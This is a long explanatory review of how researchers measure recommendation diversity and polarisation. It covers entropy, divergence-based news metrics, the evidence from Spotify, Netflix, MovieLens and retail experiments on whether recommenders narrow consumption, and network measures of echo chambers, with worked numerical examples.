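The score shares some of the weakness of average distance. A listener whose plays were spread evenly across the range from the funk song to the chant would score about 0.90, and so would count as less diverse than the person who plays only those two songs. The song space also reflects how people use music, not just how it sounds. If many people put heavy metal and dance music in their gym playlists, the two would move closer together, and someone who listened to both would appear less diverse.

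### What kind of variety does a democracy need?

A distance between songs may be good enough for music, but a distance between news articles can miss the differences people care about. Articles for and against the same budget use many of the same words, while articles on football and on tax from one party's press office do not. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested four modern news recommenders on MSN data, and the average distance between the articles' wording was between 0.98 and 0.99 for all of them. Nearly any two articles differ in wording, so the measure was almost no help in telling which recommender gave people a better range of news.

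The legal scholar Natali Helberger argued in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019) that the kind of diversity worth having depends on what democracy is for. She described four kinds of recommender, each derived from a different theory of democracy.

A liberal recommender serves the reader's autonomy. Under this model, there is little to object to if people freely choose celebrity news and get enough information to vote. Helberger also sees a use for filter bubbles in this model, as "expertise bubbles" in which informed citizens deepen their knowledge of a subject.

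A participatory recommender is designed to prepare people to take an active part in politics. It shows the main viewpoints in society in proportion to their support, and it might nudge someone who reads only about sport towards political news. A deliberative recommender is designed to encourage open-minded debate, so it gives viewpoints equal space and prioritises content with a calm tone. A critical recommender prioritises marginalised voices and may show deliberately provocative content.

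These aims conflict. An angry article by a small protest movement would suit a critical recommender but not a deliberative one. Helberger concludes there is no gold standard, and each news organisation must decide which values its recommender serves. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* objects that this field still relies on too narrow a range of theories. It argues for including agonism, which treats political conflict as a lasting part of democracy rather than something rational discussion should resolve.

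### Turning the models into numbers

*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures based on Helberger's models. Calibration compares a reader's recommendations with what they have read before (a later section covers recommenders designed to match people's past tastes). Fragmentation compares different readers' recommendations with each other. Activation measures emotional tone, representation measures which viewpoints appear, and alternative voices measures whether the people in the news belong to minorities. The table below shows how Vrijenhoek and colleagues match the measures to the models, with a dash where a model sets no target.

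| Model | Departure from the reader's usual topics | Difference between readers' lists | Emotional tone | Viewpoints | Minority voices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | Low | High | – | – | – |
| Participatory | High | Low | Medium | In proportion | Medium |
| Deliberative | – | Low | Low | Equal | – |
| Critical | – | – | High | Rarer views favoured | High |

The original formulas used different scales and mostly ignored the order of the articles. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, replaced them with a single method. Each measure compares two distributions, Q for the recommendations and P for a reference such as all available articles or the reader's history. An article at rank r gets a weight of 1/r because readers are less likely to look further down. The score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

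score = √(H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q))

H is again Shannon entropy, and M is the average of P and Q. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Take representation as an example. Half of a newspaper's political articles mention party A and half mention party B, and a reader's list has four articles in the order A, A, B, B. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so A's share of the list is

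(1 + 1/2) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.72

P is therefore (0.5, 0.5), Q is (0.72, 0.28) and M is (0.61, 0.39). The entropies of M, P and Q are 0.965, 1 and 0.855 bits, so the score is √(0.965 − 0.5 − 0.428), or about 0.19. If the newspaper changed the order to A, B, B, A, the score would fall to 0.09. Without the rank weights, both lists would score 0, although the original order puts party B where fewer people will see it.

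A high score is not inherently good or bad, and it does not show the direction of the difference. If 80% of the available articles mention party A, a list split evenly between the parties would score 0.27, and a list that gave party A 98% would score 0.26. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests news recommenders on a dataset with an uneven split between parties, says that researchers need to look at the dataset before they interpret the scores. It treats large divergences from that dataset as desirable, which makes sense only if the list differs from it in the intended direction.

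In the MSN tests, random selection diverged most from the reference on nearly every measure, and its representation score of 0.26 was about twice that of the other recommenders. Random selection would therefore look best under the critical model, where high divergence is the goal. Vrijenhoek and colleagues reject that conclusion and present the measures as tools for evaluation, not as thresholds that a recommender must pass.

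Several later projects have made RADio easier to use or extended it. *RADio-* (2025) simplifies the code and lets users choose which aspects of diversity to measure. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) calculates RADio's measures alongside average distance and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It also shows the best score possible with the articles available, so that developers do not attribute a newspaper's lack of variety to the recommender. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) applies the method to framing, for example whether articles present immigration as an economic issue or a security one.

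### Category schemes, small samples and heavy users

Every measure that uses categories depends on how they are defined. If a music service put R's three kinds of techno into one genre, R's entropy would fall from 1.58 bits to 0, even though R's listening had not changed. Similarly, when Vrijenhoek and colleagues replaced broad subjects such as "sports" with narrower ones such as American football, the average calibration score rose from around 0.6 to around 0.8 for the same recommendations and readers. Scores from studies with different categories are therefore not comparable.

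Small samples make people look less varied than they are. A listener who likes ten genres equally will hear only about 6.5 of them, on average, in their first ten plays, but will nearly always have heard all ten after 50. Vrijenhoek and colleagues found that readers with short histories had higher calibration scores, so recommendations seemed to suit them less well. Part of this difference may be real, since a recommender has less data on new readers, but a handful of past articles is also a poor record of anyone's interests.

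For the same reason, heavy users tend to look more diverse. *Editorial Trajectories in Wikipedia Reflect Underlying Hyperlink Structure* (2026) found that editors who worked on more articles generally had higher entropy and a higher effective number of subjects. If a new feed kept people on a platform longer, their diversity scores could rise simply because there was more activity to measure.

Anderson and colleagues dealt with this by ranking each Spotify user against others who had played a similar number of songs. They measured listening over 28 days, so that each day of the week appeared equally often. Users' scores in two consecutive months still had a correlation of only 0.72, which the researchers took as a sign that a month of listening is a noisy sample. Scores a year apart had a correlation of 0.56, so a person's score also reflects a fairly stable habit.

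Ranking users against each other hides changes that affect everyone equally. If a recommender made everyone's listening less varied by the same amount, their ranks would stay the same. To detect such a change, researchers need the unadjusted scores, ideally calculated from the same number of plays per person in each period.

### Labels from language models

Items usually come with topic and genre labels, but someone has to label their viewpoints. Simple rules for doing so can be badly wrong. Vrijenhoek and colleagues' software counted anyone it could not match to a Wikipedia page as a minority voice, so it would count an unknown male banker as a minority voice but not a famous Black senator. The researchers acknowledged that this was a large oversimplification.

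Language models can classify the viewpoint in a text directly. *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, could classify passages about policing-related deaths as reflecting the view of officials, civilians or neither. On 536 passages labelled by people, it had an F1 score of 0.78, against 0.38 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases the model finds, and 1 is perfect. *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints* (2025) reached about 0.92 on 402 claims covering nine viewpoints in the British immigration debate, using models trained for the task and given background on who was speaking. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't show that one method is better, and newer models may well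 beat both.

Even a fairly accurate model can distort a diversity score. Suppose someone reads 100 articles, all left-wing, and the model mislabels 20 of them as right-wing. The reader's entropy should be 0 but comes out at 0.72 bits, an effective number of 1.6 viewpoints instead of 1. A reader with an even split would still appear evenly split, because the errors would cancel out. Random errors therefore make echo chambers look milder than they are and one-sided readers harder to tell apart from balanced ones.

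If the error rate e is the same in both directions, researchers can correct for it. When the model labels a share s of someone's articles as right-wing, the true share is about (s − e) ÷ (1 − 2e), which for this reader is (0.2 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0. But models may not err equally in both directions. A model that labelled centrist articles as left-wing would make someone who read both centrist and left-wing articles seem more one-sided than they were.

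### Variety that users do not notice

A feed can score well on diversity and still seem monotonous. *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models* notes that some researchers think the standard measures match users' perceptions poorly, especially when the distances between items are based on genres. The survey *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) reports a similar criticism of distance-based measures and says it led others to propose category-based ones. Since genres are categories, that change alone may not solve the problem.

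Researchers can also ask users how diverse their recommendations seem. *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026) did this with a questionnaire and separately calculated the entropy of the films people selected. Using both measures distinguishes a recommender that changes what people choose from one that only seems more varied. Which measure matters more depends on the recommender's purpose. A music service that promises discovery has failed if its listeners notice nothing new, but a newspaper that wants its readers to encounter opposing arguments can succeed even if they don't notice the change.

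## Do recommendations narrow what people consume?

The answer depends partly on what people would have consumed otherwise, and studies use different comparisons. Podcast listening was less varied with personalised recommendations than with lists of popular podcasts. On a film-rating site, though, the range of films narrowed less for people who followed recommendations than for people who ignored them, and an experiment at an online shop found no clear change in how varied each customer's purchases were. The variety each person consumes and the variety consumed across all users also often change in different directions.

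### People narrow without recommendations too

*Exploring The Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) studied long-term users of MovieLens, a film-rating site run by academics at the University of Minnesota. According to a summary by Nguyen (2014), the researchers divided each user's ratings into blocks of ten films and measured how similar the films were, using tags that describe their content. They left out each user's early months, when people often rate films they saw before joining. They then compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had never taken any.

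Over time, MovieLens recommended a slightly narrower range of films, and users rated a narrower range too. But the range of films rated narrowed less among users who followed the recommendations than among those who ignored them. Without this comparison, the researchers might have blamed the recommender for narrowing that happened anyway.

However, the users in the two groups had chosen for themselves whether to take recommendations. People who take them may already be more curious about unfamiliar films, which would make the recommender look better than it is. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar reproduced the pattern with simulated users, whose consumption narrowed even without recommendations. Recommendations reduced the narrowing but made users' consumption more alike.

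### Music that people choose for themselves

Spotify's data, by contrast, seem to link recommendations to narrower listening. Anderson and colleagues calculated two generalist-specialist scores, which measure how varied listening is, for each subscriber in July 2019. One covered music the person had chosen, through searches, their own collections or other users' playlists. The other covered "programmed" listening, such as personalised playlists and automatic radio stations. For the vast majority of users, the music they chose was more varied than the programmed music. Users whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 had also shifted towards their own collections and away from programmed music.

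This doesn't show what people would play if Spotify stopped recommending music. Someone who puts on an automatic jazz station while working has asked for a narrow range of music, and might otherwise have played one jazz album on repeat. The programmed category also includes charts and playlists compiled by Spotify's editors, so the comparison is not purely between listeners' choices and algorithmic recommendations.

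*Follow the guides* examined algorithmic and editorial recommendations separately and found that they can have opposite effects on the diversity of people's listening, depending on the type of user. It also compared listeners with popular French radio stations. The stations' human programmers generally repeated songs more than listeners did, which can narrow listening, but they often played more songs by less popular artists, which can widen it.

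### The podcast trial

Random assignment removes self-selection. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed a randomised trial on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them had a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page. The control group's shelf held the podcasts most popular with people of each subscriber's gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, a neural network picked the podcasts based on each subscriber's music listening and demographic details.

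| Outcome | Effect of personalised recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Podcasts streamed per user | +28.9% |
| Users who streamed at least one podcast | +36.3% |
| Entropy of each listener's podcast categories | −11.5% |
| Difference between listeners' mixes of categories | +6.0% |

Each listener's podcasts became less varied, but listeners differed more from one another in what they played. The experiment's design produced some of this contrast, since control users in the same demographic group all saw the same ten podcasts.

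The fall in individual variety is also hard to interpret. The table's entropy figure leaves out the more than 90% of participants who played no podcasts. If they are counted as having zero entropy, average entropy rose by 21%, because the personalised shelf led more people to listen to something.

Most listeners played so few podcasts that the number of category tags on each one can greatly affect their measured diversity. Creators can give a podcast several tags, and the researchers split each play equally among them. *World's Best Parents* has four tags, so someone who played only that podcast would have an entropy of 2 bits, compared with 0 for someone who played only a podcast with one tag. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in diversity came from people playing podcasts with fewer tags.

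### Does narrowing increase engagement?

Holtz and colleagues call their result an "engagement-diversity trade-off" because the personalised shelf increased listening but reduced variety. A platform that maximised streams would choose the personalised shelf. The trade-off existed for Spotify, but some listeners seem to have lost variety without listening more. The researchers estimated that the whole increase in streams came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened in either group streamed about 0.08 fewer podcasts each with personalised recommendations, and their entropy, a measure of variety, fell by about 0.1 bits.

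Another Spotify experiment suggests why a platform might still recommend music similar to what people already play. Anderson and colleagues changed the order of songs in playlists such as "All Out 80s" for 540,000 users of the free service. When songs were ranked by similarity to the user's taste instead of by popularity, specialists, who have the narrowest tastes, streamed 26% more songs, and generalists streamed 10% more.

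Variety may matter more for whether people stay. Among highly active Spotify subscribers, specialists were 3 percentage points more likely than the average subscriber to have left after a year, while generalists were 7 points less likely. Among the most active users of the free service, extreme generalists were 35 points more likely than extreme specialists to become paying subscribers. Devoted music fans may be more likely both to listen widely and to pay, so this does not show that variety keeps people on Spotify. If variety does keep them, short trials will overstate the commercial value of narrow recommendations.

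### Individual and aggregate diversity

The podcast trial reduced individual diversity and increased aggregate diversity, but the reverse can happen too. Suppose Ann and Ben each divide their listening equally among the categories shown here.

| | Ann | Ben | Average individual entropy | Entropy of all plays together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate tastes | History, sport | Business, comedy | 1 bit | 2 bits |
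| Shared hits | Comedy, news, true crime | Comedy, news, true crime | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

If a recommender moves them from separate tastes to shared hits, each of them hears more categories, but the two of them together hear fewer. A personalised recommender that moved them from shared hits to separate tastes would have the opposite effect, as in the podcast trial. When everyone plays the same amount,

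aggregate entropy = average individual entropy + difference between users

For separate tastes this is 2 = 1 + 1, and for shared hits it is 1.58 = 1.58 + 0. Aggregate diversity therefore falls whenever users' consumption becomes alike faster than each user's range broadens. Fleder and Hosanagar had shown with a model and simulations in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) that recommenders could cause such a fall by leading each person to products new to them, but leading everyone to the same products.

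In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) tested whether recommendations narrow what people buy on a large retailer's Canadian website. For two weeks in August 2013, about a tenth of the site's 1.1 million visitors saw recommendations for products that buyers of the item on the page had also bought. Another tenth saw recommendations based on what people had viewed, and the rest saw none.

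Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales. With purchase-based recommendations, the five best-selling subcategories' share of purchases rose from 10% to 14.5%. Less popular products also sold more than they did without recommendations, but they lost market share because popular products gained more.

The researchers found no clear change in the variety of each customer's purchases. This is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because just 16,774 visitors bought anything and most bought a single item. Film sales did show the pattern in the example. Customers bought across more genres, while total sales became more concentrated, especially in comedy.

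People's consumption can also overlap more just because they consume more. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who adopted Spotify listened to a larger set of music, which by itself makes shared songs more likely. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that adopters' listening became less alike. But Spotify offers a huge catalogue as well as a recommender, so the recommender may not have caused the change.

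### Fewer differences without more variety

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) show in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* that when people with different tastes start consuming the same things, a recommender has not necessarily weakened their filter bubbles. In their simulation, 1,000 users choose among items that differ in quality and in genre, which is a position on a single scale. Users like high quality and genres close to their own preference, but can only estimate each item's quality and genre.

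Anwar and colleagues measure diversity within users by the average variance of the genres that one person consumes. They measure diversity between users by the variance of people's average genres. Their measure of the filter bubble effect is

filter bubble effect = diversity between users ÷ diversity within users

Suppose Ann consumes items at −6 and −4 on the genre scale, and Ben consumes items at 4 and 6. Each person's variance is 1. The filter bubble effect is the variance of their averages, −5 and 5, which is 25. A recommender then moves Ann to −2 and 0, and Ben to 0 and 2. Their averages are now −1 and 1, so the effect falls to 1. But each person's variance is still 1, so neither consumes a wider variety of items than before.

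Recommendations based on past consumption had much the same effect in the simulation. Most users had mainstream tastes, so mainstream items had the most recorded consumption and the recommender favoured them. This drew people with unusual tastes towards the mainstream. The average variety of what each user consumed barely changed, but people with unusual tastes consumed a wider range than before and people with mainstream tastes a narrower one.

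The researchers also tried highlighting the most popular items within each genre. This too made users' consumption more alike, but it greatly widened the range each user consumed. A news site that wanted its readers to read some of the same stories and also see more viewpoints might prefer this approach.

### Newer recommenders at Netflix

The retailer's recommender used a method published in 2001, and newer systems may concentrate consumption less. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. For 60 days, the control group's recommender stayed unchanged, while the treatment group received every improvement Netflix released.

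The improvements increased total viewing and shifted both recommendations and viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. The researchers, all Netflix employees, explain this by how much data each title generates. If a subscriber would most enjoy a moderately popular Danish drama, a recommender without enough data to make that match will recommend a hit instead, and the subscriber may watch nothing. A better recommender can make the match with less data, but very obscure titles still have too little data and too few potential fans for this to matter much.

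*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of Netflix viewers' choices to estimate what other recommenders would do.

| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Engagement | Consumption diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random recommendations | −16% | Minimal improvement |
| Most popular titles | −12% | Large fall |
| Matrix factorisation, an older personalisation method | −4% | Large fall |

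These estimates suggest that Netflix would lose both engagement and diversity if it returned to the simpler methods, so the trade-off in the podcast trial is not universal. But the 2025 experiment measured how viewing was spread across titles, not how varied each subscriber's viewing was. A subscriber who switched from worldwide hits to moderately popular crime dramas would fit its findings even if their own viewing became less varied.

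### News

For news, researchers have mostly compared the ways people reach articles. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, analysed the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. Reaching articles through social media or search engines was associated with greater ideological distance between readers, but also with more exposure to material from the side they liked less. Most news reading, however, came from direct visits to favourite news sites.

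Later researchers have cited this study to support opposite conclusions. Anwar and colleagues cite it as evidence that algorithms show people more diverse news, while Holtz and colleagues list it among papers that argue algorithms increase ideological segregation. Both readings have some basis, since the first concerns the variety of news each reader gets and the second concerns differences between readers.

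Fletcher and Nielsen reached a more reassuring conclusion from surveys in several countries. In *Automated Serendipity* (2018), they found that people who found news through search engines used more sources, and were more likely to use both left-leaning and right-leaning ones. They also found that people who came across news on social media by accident used more sources than people who did not use social media. But respondents may misremember what they read, and people who search for news may already be more interested in it.

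These studies do not isolate the effect of personalised ranking, because search results are only lightly personalised and social media feeds also depend on what friends share. An experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) comes closer. Holtz and colleagues report that it found that personalising part of a news website reduced the variety of what individuals read, including in parts of the site that were not personalised. The experiment covered one website, so other publishers' recommenders could have different effects.

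### Why the results conflict

Whether personalised recommendations appear to narrow or broaden consumption can depend on what they are compared with. Suppose someone would read about three topics without recommendations, four with personalised recommendations and six with a list of the day's most-read stories. Personalisation then broadens their reading compared with no recommendations and narrows it compared with the list. This may explain why the podcast trial, which compared personalisation with popularity lists, found narrowing, while the retail trial, which compared it with no recommendations, did not.

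When recommendations were compared with users' own choices, the Spotify study linked recommendations to narrower listening, while the MovieLens study found the opposite pattern for films. Self-selection may explain the difference, since curious people may be more likely to follow film recommendations, and people may turn to automatic playlists when they want more of the same. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) removes that self-selection by using data from the music site Last.fm and from Amazon to simulate users whose reliance on recommendations is set in advance. Greater reliance made individual consumption much more varied on Last.fm but made only a mild difference on Amazon. Simulated listeners may not respond as real ones do, but the Last.fm result is a further reason to doubt that Spotify's recommendations caused the narrower listening.

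Taken together, the studies support different conclusions for different kinds of content.

| Domain | Variety of one person's consumption | Variety across all users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Podcasts | Narrower than with popularity lists | Wider than with popularity lists |
| Music | Narrower in programmed listening, but cause unknown | Unknown |
| Film and television | Recommendation followers narrowed less on MovieLens; unknown on Netflix | Wider as Netflix's recommender improved |
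| Retail | No clear change | Narrower than without recommendations |
| News | Narrower on one personalised site; wider among people who use search and social media | Greater ideological distance between readers who use search and social media |

The trials also provide little evidence about long-term effects. The podcast recommendations stayed fixed for the two weeks, and Spotify hid the shelf as soon as someone played or followed a podcast. The trial therefore could not test whether a recommender that keeps learning from its users' choices narrows those choices further. The effects shrank quickly after the trial ended, but Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May, which would have made the two groups more alike in any case.

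In the retail trial, about 80% of visitors saw no recommendations, and the recommender learned from purchases across the whole site. If every visitor had seen recommendations, popular products would have sold more, and the recommender would then have promoted those products even more. The trial may therefore understate how much recommendations concentrate sales when a shop shows them to everyone.

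## How are polarisation and echo chambers measured?

Polarisation exists only between people, so measuring it requires data on a whole population, whereas researchers can calculate consumption diversity from one person's history. Some measures of polarisation describe how opinions are distributed. Others describe who shares an audience or a network, or whether several social divisions coincide. The same population can be divided according to one measure and not according to another.

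### Two camps, or a centre with fringes

Suppose a survey places everyone on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In country A, half the people are at −0.5 and half at 0.5. In country B, 75% are at 0 and 12.5% are at each extreme. Most people would probably call A more polarised, because it has two camps and nobody in the centre.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the same for A and B. Everyone in A is 0.5 from the mean, which gives 0.5² = 0.25. In B, a quarter of the people are 1 from the mean and the rest are at the mean, which gives 0.25 × 1² = 0.25.

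The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed an index in 1994 that does separate the two countries:

ER = the sum of πᵢ^(1+α) × πⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ| over all pairs of groups i and j, counting each pair in both orders

Here πᵢ is the share of people in group i and yᵢ is the group's position. If α is 0, the index is the average distance between two people chosen at random. A higher α gives large groups more weight, on the theory that people identify more strongly with a group when it is bigger. With α = 1, the calculations are:

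A: 2 × (0.5² × 0.5 × 1) = 0.25

B: 0.75² × (0.125 + 0.125) + 2 × 0.125² × (0.75 × 1 + 0.125 × 2) ≈ 0.17

With α = 0 the results would be 0.5 and 0.44, a much smaller contrast.

Polarisation can also be measured with the bimodality coefficient, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) include in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of definitions and measures. In a large sample it is (skewness² + 1) ÷ kurtosis, where skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is and kurtosis how heavy its tails are. A value above 0.55 usually means the distribution is skewed or has two peaks. The table adds two more countries to show where the measures give different results.

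| Country | Variance | Bimodality coefficient | Esteban–Ray (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: half at −0.5, half at 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B: 75% at 0, 12.5% at each extreme | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| C: 99% at −0.5, 1% at 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| D: half at −0.01, half at 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.005 |

The bimodality coefficient separates country A from country B very clearly, but it is 1 for any population with exactly two positions, even if the split is lopsided or the disagreement is small. Wang and colleagues pair it with a balance ratio, the size of the smaller camp divided by that of the larger. This ratio would detect the lopsided split in country C but not the small disagreement in country D.

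The Esteban–Ray index gives sensible results for all four, but it depends on how the researcher divides people into groups. Suppose half of each camp in A moves 0.01 to the left and the other half 0.01 to the right. If the researcher now counts four groups instead of two, the index falls from 0.25 to 0.13, although people's positions have barely changed. Index values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies divide the scale in the same way.

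Variance and the Esteban–Ray index both reach zero only when everyone agrees, so a recommender could fully minimise either one only by eliminating disagreement. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre list 25 formal measures of polarisation in *Polarization as Probabilistic Dependence* and object that many of them are unsafe to optimise for this reason.

### Who shares an audience

For news, researchers can ask whether the two sides visit the same outlets. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, borrowed an index from research on racial segregation. A reader's conservative exposure is the conservative share of the audience of the sites they visit, averaged over those sites. The isolation index is then

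isolation = average conservative exposure of conservatives − average conservative exposure of liberals

Suppose there are equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, and only two news sites, one for each side. Each person visits one site, and 80% of each group choose their own side's site. The average conservative exposure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for conservatives and 0.32 for liberals, so the index is the difference, 0.36, or 36 percentage points. It would be 0 if everyone used the same site and 100 points if conservatives and liberals never shared a site.

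For online news in the United States, the average conservative's exposure was 60.6% and the average liberal's was 53.1%, so the index was only 7.5 points. Online news was more segregated than most offline news, but much less than people's personal contacts. The index was 18.7 points for neighbours, 24.3 for family and 39.4 for the people respondents discussed politics with.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) matched American voters to their Twitter accounts and compared the politics of their neighbourhoods with the politics of the accounts they followed. Voters of both parties were more segregated offline than online. The study concludes that online environments increase exposure to the other side, but that is hard to establish from this comparison, because people may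 never speak to their neighbours or see most posts from the accounts they follow.

The isolation index can also miss segregation within a platform that a recommender creates. If liberals and conservatives all use YouTube, the index for YouTube is zero, even if the recommender never shows the two groups the same video. To detect a filter bubble, researchers would have to treat each video or article as a separate outlet, which requires records of what each person saw.

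### Who links to whom

Researchers often study social media through the network of follows, reposts or replies. Assortativity is the correlation between the political leanings of linked users in this network. It is 1 if people link only to their own side, about 0 if links are unrelated to politics and −1 if every link crosses sides. When both sides have the same number of links, assortativity equals the share of links within sides minus the share between them, so a network with 90% of its links within sides scores 0.8.

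A simpler measure, the external–internal (EI) index, subtracts the number of internal links from the number of external links and divides by the total. Unlike assortativity, it does not adjust for group size. If 90% of users support one party and everyone links at random, about 82% of links will join people on the same side (0.9² + 0.1²). The EI index is then −0.64, which suggests strong segregation, while assortativity is 0. The EI index reflects the fact that most supporters of the larger party are in an echo chamber, and assortativity reflects the fact that nobody has sought out like-minded people.

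Both measures require researchers to know each user's politics. In *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015) instead inferred each user's side from the network of retweets. They collected the tweets that used a set of related hashtags and linked two users if there were at least two retweets between them. An algorithm then divided the users into two sides with few links between them.

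To score the separation, they used random walks. Each walk starts at a random user on one side and follows links at random until it reaches one of the most-linked users on either side. The random-walk controversy score is

RWC = P(X|X) × P(Y|Y) − P(X|Y) × P(Y|X)

where P(X|Y) is the probability that a walk that ended on side Y had started on side X. The score is close to 1 if walks rarely cross and close to 0 if they cross about as often as they stay.

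Take a network of eight people. Each side has one prominent user with links to three ordinary users, and the only link between the sides joins Dana, an ordinary user on side X, to Eli, one on side Y. A walk from Dana goes straight to X's prominent user half the time. Otherwise it goes to Eli, and from there it returns to Dana half the time. The chance p that it ends on side X is therefore

p = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × p, which gives p = 2/3

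Walks from the other three users on side X always end on side X, so the side's average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 11/12. Side Y is a mirror image, so the score is (11/12)² − (1/12)², or about 0.83. If the other ordinary users also paired up across the divide, as Dana and Eli did, the score would fall to 0.5.

Garimella and colleagues tested their approach on 20 Twitter topics from 2015. Half were controversial, such as an Indian ban on beef, and half were not, such as Mother's Day and an earthquake in Nepal. Their score distinguished the controversial topics from the others well. Networks that linked users who shared the same hashtags or web pages did not show clear sides, even on highly controversial topics.

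The approach always divides a discussion into two sides, even if it has none or more than two. It also scores the same network that it used to find the sides, and an algorithm that looks for the split with the fewest links across it will usually find one with few. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of polarisation when similar but uncontroversial discussions score low, as they did in this test.

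### Retweets and mentions can give opposite answers

Whether users appear polarised can depend on which interactions a researcher counts as links between them. Garimella and colleagues describe a study by Conover and others of political tweets about American midterm elections. The retweet network was highly segregated by party, but the network of mentions, in which one user names another in a tweet, was not.

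*Social Media Polarization and Echo Chambers in the Context of COVID-19* (2021) found a similar contrast. It sorted Twitter users into ten equal groups along a political scale and ran random walks from each. In the retweet network, about 80% of walks that started in the two groups at one end finished in the three groups nearest that end, whereas an even spread would put 30% there. Walks in the mention network were much more likely to finish far from where they started. The study suggests that people were using mentions to address or criticise their opponents.

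Retweets usually show whom people endorse, and mentions show whom they talk to or about. Someone who often argues with members of the other party may retweet only members of their own, so a segregated retweet network is weak evidence of an echo chamber. Neither network measures exposure, because people see many posts they don't retweet or reply to.

Links also don't record tone. Knitters and motor-racing fans may rarely retweet each other but feel no ill will. Conversely, a platform that promoted insults might provoke more replies between the parties, which would make its mention network look better integrated. This is a realistic worry because the audit by Epstein and colleagues found that people on X often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Analysing the text helps a little. Garimella and colleagues found that a wide spread of positive and negative sentiment reliably indicated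 controversy, but people can express strong and opposite feelings about a policy without disliking each other.

### When separate divisions coincide

A society can become more divided without anyone's opinion on any single issue becoming more extreme. This happens through what political scientists call sorting, in which divisions line up so that people who disagree about taxes, for example, also differ in religion, wealth and where they live.

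Thorburn and colleagues measure it with what they call sortedness, which uses Shannon entropy (H), the measure of spread from the section on consumption diversity. For two attributes X and Y, their formula simplifies to

sortedness = (H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)) ÷ the smaller of H(X) and H(Y)

The top line is how much knowing one attribute reveals about the other. The paper's example uses politics and wealth, and the version below adds numbers for three towns of 100 people.

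| Left, rich | Left, poor | Right, rich | Right, poor | Sortedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

All three towns have 50 people on the left and 50 on the right, so their politics have the same variance and the same Esteban–Ray index. In the first town, left-wing residents are as similar in wealth to their right-wing neighbours as to their left-wing ones. In the third, all of a resident's political opponents also belong to the other economic class.

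Sortedness avoids the problem of unanimity because it can fall to zero while every opinion keeps as many supporters as before. In principle, a platform could therefore reduce it without favouring a party or policy. Thorburn and colleagues don't regard zero as ideal, however, because people whose beliefs were wholly independent would have little in common with their own families and communities.

There is some evidence that sorting is dangerous. *Societal Sorting as a Systemic Risk of Recommenders* (Thorburn and colleagues, 2024), summarised in ACM RecSys' *Accepted Contributions*, cites research which found that civil war was less likely to break out where ethnic divisions cut across religion, class or region. In the paper's simple model, where recommendations change people's preferences, personalised engagement-based ranking tended to increase sorting. Nobody has shown that a real feed has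 this effect.

Sorting can also increase while echo chambers weaken. Thorburn and colleagues mention a simulation in which more exposure to national or global news increased partisan sorting. If people mostly talk to others nearby, a party's supporters in two regions may disagree on many issues. Once both groups follow the same national arguments, those regional differences can disappear. An isolation index would record the wider contact as an improvement.

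The measure covers only the attributes that researchers include, and a country split into two hostile camps over one question would score zero if that question were unrelated to everything else in the data. Thorburn and colleagues also leave open whether scores are comparable between studies with different numbers of attributes.

### One name, several formulas

Wang and colleagues tried to unify the field's definitions, and their survey shows how difficult that is. They say a user is in an echo chamber if everyone the user follows holds nearly the same beliefs and the user's feed comes from those people. By that definition, a user who follows even one person with clearly different beliefs would not be in an echo chamber.

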